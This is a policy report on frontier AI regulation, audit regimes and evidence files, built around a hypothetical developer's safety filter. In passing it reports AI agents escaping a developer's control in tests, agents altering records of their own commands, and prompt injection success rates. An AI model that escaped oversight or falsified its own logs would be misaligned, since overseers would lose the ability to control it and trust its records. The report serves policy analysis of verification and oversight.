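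Two findings are relevant to enforcement. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, which would make it hard for a prosecutor to prove that a company had broken its commitment.

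The percentages depend on the benchmark, which adapts risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI researchers helped develop it, and another group might weight the criteria differently. The study also scored only whether a document contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A developer with an excellent filter and a two-page framework would score badly. The hospital should therefore read a low score as a sign that the company has made few commitments it can be held to, and look elsewhere for evidence of whether the filter works.

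The study can't show whether SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer, because the law took effect only in January 2026, but it does provide a baseline. If the same researchers scored the frameworks again after a year or two of enforcement and found lower scores for specific thresholds but more topics covered, that would be good evidence that companies were writing defensively. OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, so at least its document will be different.

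### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent dispute over the duty to follow a framework began a few weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will not release a model rated High until it has put safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without some of the required safeguards and so might have broken the law.

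OpenAI had released the model with safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and using classifiers to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. The complaint concerned different safeguards, meant to prevent the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

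*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides' arguments. OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on proxy tests and internal experts' opinion. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

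The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. The group added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, thought the wording wasn't ambiguous.

OpenAI treated its two uncertainties differently. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it applied the cyber safeguards as a precaution. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, yet in that case it relied on the proxies and left out the extra safeguards. Its reading of the framework may still be right. But if a company can choose how to read an ambiguous rule when a model is ready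 to launch, outsiders can't predict from the rule what the company will do.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty or ruling is publicly known. A ruling against OpenAI would have established only that the company broke its plan. Finding out whether GPT-5.3-Codex would deceive its users would have required testing the model.

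### Checking what developers disclose

The Carnegie report says the "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. SB 53 does little to provide that power. It gives no one the right to inspect a developer or test a model, and it doesn't require developers to give anyone access. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Seth and Sankarapu's audit gap is a broader version of the same objection. Illinois has gone further than California on this point with an audit law.

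The Hugging Face attack was an early test of how much the law would make developers disclose. OpenAI disclosed the attack although SB 53 did not require it to, according to Politico reporting cited by The Next Web. The definitions in AGORA's copy of the law suggest why. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. Other harm counts only if a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

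One further category that might fit covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour. METR found agents that had altered part of the record of their commands. But lawyers could argue at length about whether this materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to decide whether to report it.

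A law meant to build evidence before a disaster thus did not cover one of the year's most informative safety failures. This should particularly concern defenders of disclosure, because a near miss gives lawmakers the kind of evidence they hope to gather. OpenAI previously fought the law but has since asked California to toughen it, according to The Next Web.

California has instead responded to the attack under older laws. At the end of September, California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information from OpenAI. On 16 November the state sued. The caption of California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

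California's complaint against OpenAI is largely about the difference between claiming to have safeguards and having safeguards that work. It alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own policies and continuing to test despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

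According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has ruled on the allegations.

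The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. SB 53's maximum for one violation is 400 times that amount, but a court could count many violations if it treated each misleading statement separately.

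The suit has already produced information that SB 53 did not. The complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which agents escaped OpenAI's control in tests. This figure comes from what the company itself reported to the state and does not mean 80 confirmed attacks on other organisations. The state also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is accurate, the Attorney General has struggled to learn what happened in these tests even with subpoena power, which a hospital does not have.

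A government can therefore verify some claims by suing, which supports part of the Carnegie argument. But a lawsuit starts after something has gone wrong and may take years, while the hospital has to decide about Fernhill's filter before it signs a contract.

### Wording that would require evidence of effectiveness

Lawmakers could keep SB 53's structure but change what developers must disclose. The table lists suggested wording for five of the law's duties and the main burden each would place on a developer like Fernhill.

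| SB 53 now requires | Wording that would require effectiveness evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of risk assessments | "For each safeguard relied on, the claimed failure rate, the assumed attacker, the conditions of use and the date on which the claim expires" | A few weeks of staff time, and a claim that others can prove false |
| Summaries of results | "The number of testers, attempts and hours, the results of every run, and the result of the same attacks with the safeguard off" | About $600,000 per test in Fernhill's case |
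| The extent of third-party involvement | "Whether outside evaluators attacked the released system, with what access, and their conclusions in their own words" | Fees, possible delay, and the risk of leaks |
| A new report for a substantially modified model | "Or for a change to any safeguard on which the last report relied" | Frequent reports, unless the law exempts minor changes |
| Compliance with the developer's own framework | "Commitments specific enough for a third party to determine whether the developer kept them" | Less freedom to adapt, and perhaps less ambitious commitments |

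The $600,000 estimate is for 300 testers who make ten attempts each, at two hours per attempt and $100 an hour. If there were no failures and each tester's attempts were modestly correlated, this would support a failure rate of about 1 in 500. Repeating a tenth of the attempts with the filter off would add $60,000. Fernhill's claim expires after six months, so the testing would be done twice a year and cost roughly $1.3 million, or about 0.3 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

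That is affordable but more than SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, so a company that cared only about money might skip the tests and pay the fine. Lawmakers who adopted the second change would also need to raise the penalty, perhaps to a share of revenue as in the EU.

The first change is the easiest and should come first, because without a stated claim nobody can tell what a test was meant to show. Developers will object that a published failure rate invites lawsuits when an attack succeeds, but SB 53 already exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which answers much of this objection. The exemption would protect Fernhill if it claimed a failure rate of 1 in 500 based on a sound test and the true rate proved to be 1 in 300, but not if it had hidden the runs that pointed to 1 in 300.

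Security is a better objection to the second and third changes. The developer could send the details of successful attacks to the state and publish only the success rate, the effort involved and the evaluator's conclusion. SB 53 already lets developers redact for security reasons if they describe what they removed, explain why as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years.

The fourth change could be the most annoying, because a developer that retrained its filter every day would have to file 365 reports a year. Lawmakers could avoid this by adopting the rule suggested for Fernhill's retrained filters. Under that rule, a filter that still stopped all the old attacks would need a new report only every three months.

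The fifth change borrows from SB 1047, which would have required protocols specific enough for a third party to check. On its own, this change could backfire, because a company could set precise but easy targets. Fernhill might promise that its filter will block at least 60 percent of harmful requests and keep that promise every year. But readers could at least see the target and compare it with a rival's.

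The state would need new sections in the law and trained staff to have a power like the Commission's to test released models, but it would not have to test every model. If it picked one in five developers at random each year and repeated part of each one's published test, Fernhill would have about a two in three chance of being checked within five years.

These changes all concern what a developer must report. Fernhill could comply with all of them, state truthfully that one attempt in 20 gets a complete answer, and still sell the model. To prevent that, a legislature would have to set a maximum failure rate, as the USDA did for *Salmonella*, or adopt a ban on unreasonable risk like the one New York removed.

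## What outside auditors examine, and who chooses and pays them

Fernhill could meet every duty in SB 53 and still have no one but its own staff attack the filter. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Other states, members of Congress and the developers themselves have also proposed or promised audits, but the word covers very different jobs. An auditor at Fernhill might have to decide any of these:

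- Did the company follow its plan? The auditor looks for records showing that staff ran the 1,000-request test before release and that the filter reached 98 percent.
- Do its controls operate as intended? The auditor checks that every request passes through the filter, that accounts close after ten blocked conversations, and that the person who is supposed to be able to stop a launch really can.
- Is the remaining risk acceptable? The auditor estimates how often a determined attacker would succeed and compares the answer with a level that someone has chosen.

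An auditor can largely determine from records and interviews whether a company followed its plan, but needs evidence of how well the safeguards work to judge the remaining risk.

### What the laws and pledges ask for

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies much of SB 53 and adds an audit requirement. From 2028, a large frontier developer must retain a third party each year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, so the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its plan. The audit report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

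Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes this as a move from transparency to verification. That is fair, but the auditor checks whether the developer followed a framework that the developer wrote. If Fernhill commits only to "evaluate safeguards as appropriate" in its framework, an auditor will struggle to find a deviation.

The Act gives a determined auditor one way to examine the filter itself. The section that the audit covers also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to judge whether the "99 percent" in Fernhill's system card is misleading. A careful auditor would ask to see all six test runs or repeat the test. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises the audit as covering compliance with the Act's obligations. On a literal reading,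 though, the auditor doesn't have to check whether Fernhill reported its safety incidents, because that duty is in a different section.

Fernhill must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The Act doesn't mention access to the model, so an auditor who wanted to attack the filter would have to argue that such access was reasonably necessary. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Fernhill must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe the auditor's methods, so unless Fernhill redacts that part, the hospital could see whether the auditor tested anything. The hospital couldn't normally learn this from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, because the findings are usually confidential. A developer that skips the audit faces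 a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

California began by regulating auditors. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and neither law requires a developer to have an audit. From 2029, according to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor must report whether the company followed its own safety standards, and must list anything within the report's scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. Those lists would be very useful to the hospital, but the auditor gives the report to the developer, and the law doesn't require the developer to publish it.

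SB 813 creates a voluntary upper tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), which the state designates as having expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing how to measure them. That expertise could make an IVO well placed to judge whether a remaining risk is acceptable, but the law sets no level of acceptable risk. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) leaves the search for standards to working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

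A developer's main legal reason to use the framework is that it might be sued. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A legal guide on Mondaq calls the phrase unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The wording refers only to whether an audit took place, not to what it found, although a victim's lawyer would presumably bring up a bad result.

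An earlier version of SB 813 would have protected certified developers from liability, according to the AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The essay also reports that the bill failed, but the legislature later passed a milder version on 30 August.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which requires the state to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). In the order, Newsom also asked experts whether to place independent monitors inside AI companies and whether outsiders should verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk reports. The order started a review of these measures but did not immediately impose them on anyone, according to CBS News'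 *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

The experts' recommendations came out on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they want baseline standards set by the state, not the companies, and mandatory independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Such a law would come much closer to addressing whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because Fernhill would no longer choose its own pass mark. No such law exists yet, and legislators can't introduce bills until they return on 7 December.

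Two other schemes rely on IVOs. AI Frontiers describes a Connecticut pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. If Congress passes the bill, Illinois could let developers follow it instead of the state law, provided that the federal audits were at least about as strict.

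On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

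Embedded evaluators could learn things that a visiting auditor would miss. An evaluator working inside OpenAI on 27 June could have asked why staff left a test running after a security alert. METR and Redwood's researchers found within six days on site that agents had altered records of their own commands. But a promise of access leaves open questions such as whether evaluators may publish a finding the company dislikes and who can remove them. A buyer should ask for those terms before giving the promise much weight.

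| Scheme | What the auditor examines | Who picks the auditor | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the developer's framework and disclosure duties, and internal controls | Developer | Compulsory every year from 2028 |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Developer | Voluntary for developers; auditors must register from 2029 |
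| Connecticut pilot | Whatever the approved IVO's certificate covers | Typically the developer | May help in court |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk management | Developer, from a licensed list | Bill introduced in July 2026 |
| White House Accord and embedded evaluators | Whatever each company agrees to | Each company | Voluntary |

### How much the auditor takes on trust

The strength of an audit's conclusions can vary widely with the auditor's time and access. One auditor might spend three weeks with a test account and a folder of documents, while another spends six months at the same company reading logs and interviewing staff. Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels to grade audits by this difference in strength.

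| Level | Time | Typical access | Taken on trust | What the auditor can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of the model, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards |
| 2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; unredacted safety cases; staff across several departments | That the sampled areas are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Sloppiness, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined |
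| 3 (high) | Several years | All models in full; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs |

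Suppose Fernhill ran its filter test six times and reported only the best run. A level 1 auditor would probably repeat the company's figure, or test the filter briefly and find nothing obviously wrong. A level 2 auditor would reproduce a sample of the company's own evaluations, and could find the other five runs in the logs. If Fernhill also ran an unfiltered service for one large customer without telling anyone, the level 2 auditor might miss it. A level 3 auditor, who can see every deployment, should find it. Even after a level 4 audit, someone would have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

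An Illinois auditor has to report gaps between a company's documents and its actual practice, but Brundage and colleagues say that a level 1 audit can't detect them. The Illinois Act doesn't specify an audit level. It requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few of either exist so far for frontier AI. An audit firm could therefore offer Fernhill a three-week document review and call it best practice. The state could prevent this by issuing guidance that it expects a level 2 audit.

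Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and say the most advanced companies should reach level 2 soon. They loosely estimate that level 1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 costs $1 million or more, and the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. For the smallest company the Illinois law covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

The paper describes level 3 as very difficult today and level 4 as infeasible. At level 3, the auditor must confirm that the company has not hidden a large training run. This requires a complete account of the company's computing, with cryptographic records that tie each model to the computation that produced it. The company also needs automatic monitoring for drift in a model's behaviour, and must open its internal safety discussions to outsiders for years. Level 4 adds proof that the hardware has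 not been tampered with, which includes destroying sample chips to inspect them. Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs supply parts of this, but they are either slow or open to physical attack. In January 2026, the paper estimated that level 3 might be feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Those dates look optimistic, and several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more auditing.

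Level 3 requires the auditor's pay to come from somewhere other than the company under audit, which funding research can't achieve. As long as Illinois lets developers pay their auditors, its audits can't reach level 3, however good the technology gets.

### What happens when a company pays its own auditor

The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

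They split 473 plants at random into two groups. In one group, plants went on hiring auditors as before. In the other, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers returned unannounced to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

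Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many auditors simply wrote down a number slightly below the limit. In the reformed group, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from picking more honest people.

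Based on these figures, a reader would have put the chance that a plant complied at 41 percent before seeing its audit report. Under the old system, 93 percent of plants got a clean report, so a clean report raised that chance to at most 44 percent, assuming every compliant plant got one. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which makes the report slightly less informative than the hospital's invented certificate. If the reform cut false reports on particulates by 80 percent, a clean report would have raised the chance to about 80 percent.

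Plants in the reformed group also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, mostly because the worst polluters improved. The regulator reserved its severe penalties for extreme violations, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the auditors got nearly all of them together. If the repeat measurements caused most of the improvement, assigning AI auditors at random would achieve little without them. Frontier AI also lacks some of the conditions that made those measurements effective. An engineer in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second red team that gets past Fernhill's filter may be more skilled than the first, and "substantially complied" has no unit of measurement. Repeat checks would work best on narrow facts,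 such as how often the same set of attacks succeeds, or whether the logs contain five unreported runs.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found a similar pattern in nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply large retailers and brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did, and fewer when the individual auditor had been to the factory before. The study was observational, so other differences between the audits may explain part of the pattern. The finding about repeat visits is still a reason to rotate embedded evaluators, who would otherwise get to know the staff they examine.

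Illinois and SB 813 both forbid a developer to make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and Illinois also forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other. But a developer can follow these rules and still base its decision to rehire the auditor on this year's result. Suppose an audit of Fernhill is worth $1 million a year, and a critical report would lower the auditor's chance of being rehired from 90 to 50 percent. Reporting honestly would then cost the auditor an expected $400,000 in next year's revenue.

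The prospect of a job with the company creates a similar pressure. Under AB 1405, an individual can't negotiate for a job at the company while taking part in its audit, and can't audit a subject they were responsible for there within the past year. An earlier version also barred auditors from accepting a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law dropped that, so an auditor could apply to work at Fernhill right after signing its report.

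Access to models can influence auditors as much as money. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An evaluator that charged nothing would still feel that pressure if it needed early access to models for its research. A legal right of access would relieve the pressure, because Fernhill could no longer shut out an evaluator that had embarrassed it.

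### The case for licensed private verifiers

Despite these problems, many people who want stronger oversight of AI favour private verifiers. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, calls her version "regulatory markets". The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get complete answers about weapons. It licenses private regulators, and every developer has to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators work out how to achieve the outcome and compete on the quality and cost of their methods. If a regulator lets its clients miss the target, the government takes away its licence.

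Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, has argued for a related scheme that he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation and backed SB 813.

Like Coglianese and Lazer's case for management rules, the argument starts from the premise that companies know more than regulators and that fixed rules soon go out of date. A private verifier can pay specialists more than a government usually does and can change its methods in a week. It would also test several developers, so a trick that got past one company's filter could be added to the next company's test.

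AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Verifiers would then compete to please the companies they judge. Suppose five licensed IVOs each have an independent 20 percent chance of passing an unsound filter. If the state assigns one at random, the filter has a 20 percent chance of passing. If Fernhill can sound out all five in private and hire whichever seems most favourable, the chance that at least one would pass it is 67 percent. This can happen without any corruption, as long as the IVOs' methods differ and Fernhill can choose after getting an idea of what each would conclude.

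Supporters can reply that an auditor's reputation keeps it honest, but this may not work when its mistakes are unlikely to be discovered. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview from a group that advised on some of these bills, points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's accounts. Andersen lost its reputation only because Enron went bankrupt and the truth came out. If an IVO wrongly approved Fernhill's filter, the mistake could go unnoticed for many years, because few people attempt a biological attack. The Gujarat auditors presumably had reputations too, and the plants may well have valued them for their leniency.

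A better reply is that the threat of losing a licence can keep auditors honest when concern for their reputation can't. SB 813 requires the state to develop procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or failure to follow appropriate standards. This could work well if the state finds bad audits before a catastrophe reveals them, but to do that it would need to repeat some of the work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. SB 813 requires each IVO to report to the state each year on its methods and funding, but doesn't require anyone to repeat an audit.

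The state could also choose the auditors. California's experts, who included Hadfield, recommended that the state license IVOs and consider assigning audits to them. Assignment would stop developers from shopping around, while keeping the speed and expertise of private firms. The companies would apparently still pay, since the experts also suggested a surcharge on the fees they pay to auditors. Direct payment matters less when a company can't choose its auditor, but paying auditors from a central pool would be cleaner. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, and it could collect money for audits in the same way.

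### Insurance and public testing

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An auditor who wrongly approves Fernhill's filter still gets paid, but an insurer who does so may have to pay for the damage. Suppose an insurer covers Fernhill for $1 billion and thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year. Its expected payout is $1 million a year. If the real chance is 1 in 100, the expected payout is $10 million, and the insurer has undercharged by $9 million a year. The insurer therefore has a strong reason to hire the best testers it can find and to believe them when they find problems.

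Insurers have improved safety in this way before. Steam boilers often exploded in nineteenth-century America, and from 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company both insured and inspected them. It had frequent accidents to learn from, which an insurer of frontier AI would lack. The insurer that undercharged Fernhill would probably go ten years without a claim, and meanwhile its low premiums would win business from insurers that had judged the risk correctly. Insurance works better for smaller, more frequent harms, such as an agent damaging a customer's records, because claims soon reveal which insurers mispriced the risk.

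Insurers also have less reason to prevent a disaster when the damage could far exceed what they would pay. If a biological attack did $50 billion of damage and the policy paid at most $1 billion, the insurer would bear only 2 percent of the loss and would have reason to spend on prevention accordingly. Nuclear power raised a similar problem in the United States. Private insurers would not cover the largest possible accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which required plant owners to carry insurance but capped their liability. Victims of a biological attack would also have to prove that Fernhill's model had helped the attacker, and a court might take years to decide. Insurers are also unsure about covering AI, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude it from policies.

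Insurance and auditing could still support each other. If the insurer hires the auditor, the party paying for the audit wants to know the truth, much like the buyers in the supply-chain study. Fernhill would still choose its insurer, but an insurer that is lenient to win the contract at least risks its own money.

A government can also do the testing itself. Britain's AI Security Institute has no developer fees to lose, and it has beaten the safeguards of every system it has tried, which suggests that it feels little pressure to flatter developers. That record also weakens the claim that governments can't attract people with the necessary skills. But the Institute relies on developers' cooperation for early access, so it still faces the soft pressure that Saurous described. A public tester also depends on politicians, who may want a national company to succeed or may cut the budget.

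Most states couldn't test every model in depth, so public testing makes most sense as a check on the private auditors. A state laboratory could pick a few audits at random and repeat part of each after the auditors had signed their reports. Each auditor would then know that the laboratory might soon attack the same filter. This would cost far less than having a public body audit everyone. The Illinois and California laws don't require such checks, or the random assignment and central payment that the Gujarat researchers used.

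### How few auditors there are

Nobody has an official count of the people who can do this work, though California must open a registry by December 2027 that could start to provide one. There appear to be very few. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used the same firm, Irregular, so all four were affected when it left an internet connection open in its tests. Brundage and colleagues list rapidly increasing the number of auditors among the most urgent challenges and call for an accreditation programme. They report that assessors had carried out early pilots at level 1.

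A level 2 requirement would occupy about 60 full-time specialists if auditing each of the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks took a team of ten six months a year. These teams could be hard to staff because they would need people who can attack a filter, read a model's internals, judge an answer about pathogens and investigate a computer network. Many of those people work for the developers, which pay very well.

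The shortage of qualified auditors also makes independence harder to achieve. Strict limits on past employment exclude the people who know most about how these companies work, but relaxing the limits lets those people judge their friends. Random assignment is much less useful if only two firms are qualified and one of them helped design Fernhill's tests. AB 1405 bars that firm from auditing its own work, so the state would have only one firm to assign.

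Accounting firms could fill part of the gap. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own professional standards. Accountants already know how to sample records and test whether staff follow a procedure, so they could do much of what Illinois requires. But to test the filter by attacking it, accounting firms would have to hire from the same small group of specialists as everyone else.

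While specialists are scarce, regulators will make better use of them by having accountants check whether a company followed its plan and having specialists examine the safeguards. The Illinois law allows this, since an auditor can show its competence by contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The hospital can tell which kind of audit Fernhill had from the published report, which must list the people who took part and describe what they did.

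## Assembling and judging evidence that outsiders can check

The hospital could learn from a published audit report who examined Fernhill and what they did. To judge the filter, it also needs to know what Fernhill claims about it, how well it withstood attacks, and whether version 7 is still running. That evidence would normally be spread across a system card, a certificate, several contracts and many logs, most of which outsiders can't see. Fernhill could collect it in one evidence file.

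### What goes in the file

| In the file | Who can check it, and how | What a reader loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim and threat model | Anyone, by reading them | Any way to prove the claim wrong |
| The test protocol, with attempts and hours for each tester | A laboratory, by repeating a sample; a statistician, from the counts | The means to tell 3,000 separate attempts from one trick tried 3,000 times |
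| Every run, including the attacks that worked | An auditor, by comparing the file with the logs | Protection against a best-of-six result |
| The testers' names, access, pay and right to publish | Anyone, by asking the testers; an auditor, by reading the contracts | The means to tell a strong filter from a weak attack |
| Proof of which system they tested | A customer's software, by checking hashes or an attestation; a laboratory, by comparing answers | The link between the result and the product |
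| Monitoring results since release | An auditor or regulator, by planting disguised attacks | Early warning that the filter has stopped working |
| Conditions that void the conclusion | Anyone, by comparing them with a public list of changes | A date after which to ignore the result |

The protocol has to define what counts as an attempt, because the choice of unit can greatly change the reported figure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains two results on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. In OpenAI's own test, its GPT-6 Astra model resisted 99.79 percent of attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, estimated an 8.5 percent chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. If attempts were independent, OpenAI's figure would imply about a 3 percent chance of at least one success in 15. The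 tests used different attacks, which may explain the remaining difference. Still, a reader who saw only the 99.79 percent figure would think the model much more resistant than would a reader who saw both results.

For each attack that worked, the file should record what the attacker obtained, what Fernhill changed, and whether the attack still works. It should include the ten requests that got past the earlier filter. If a developer's file lists no successful attack on any version, a reader should suspect weak testing or missing records, because the AI Security Institute's testers reliably find attacks that work.

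The terms of each test matter because one firm may test under different terms for different projects. In December Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 safety benchmarks. The company says it pays for these tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest, and it contrasts these tests with the private evaluations it conducts for AI laboratories. Those terms are good, but a company that also sells to laboratories has some reason not to annoy them, so Fernhill's file should list a tester's other contracts with Fernhill as well as the fee for this one.

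Anthropic's latest models show why outsiders need proof that the system tested is the one customers use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Fable, which anyone can use, has strict safeguards, while Mythos, which vetted organisations can apply for, has looser ones. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the underlying model before release. Such a test can show what the model can do, but it may not include the filters that Fable's customers get.

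In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the models' system card, Mowshowitz adds that METR received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. That difference makes a test of dangerous abilities more cautious. In a test of safeguards, however, an early version could do better or worse than the released one, and readers couldn't tell which.

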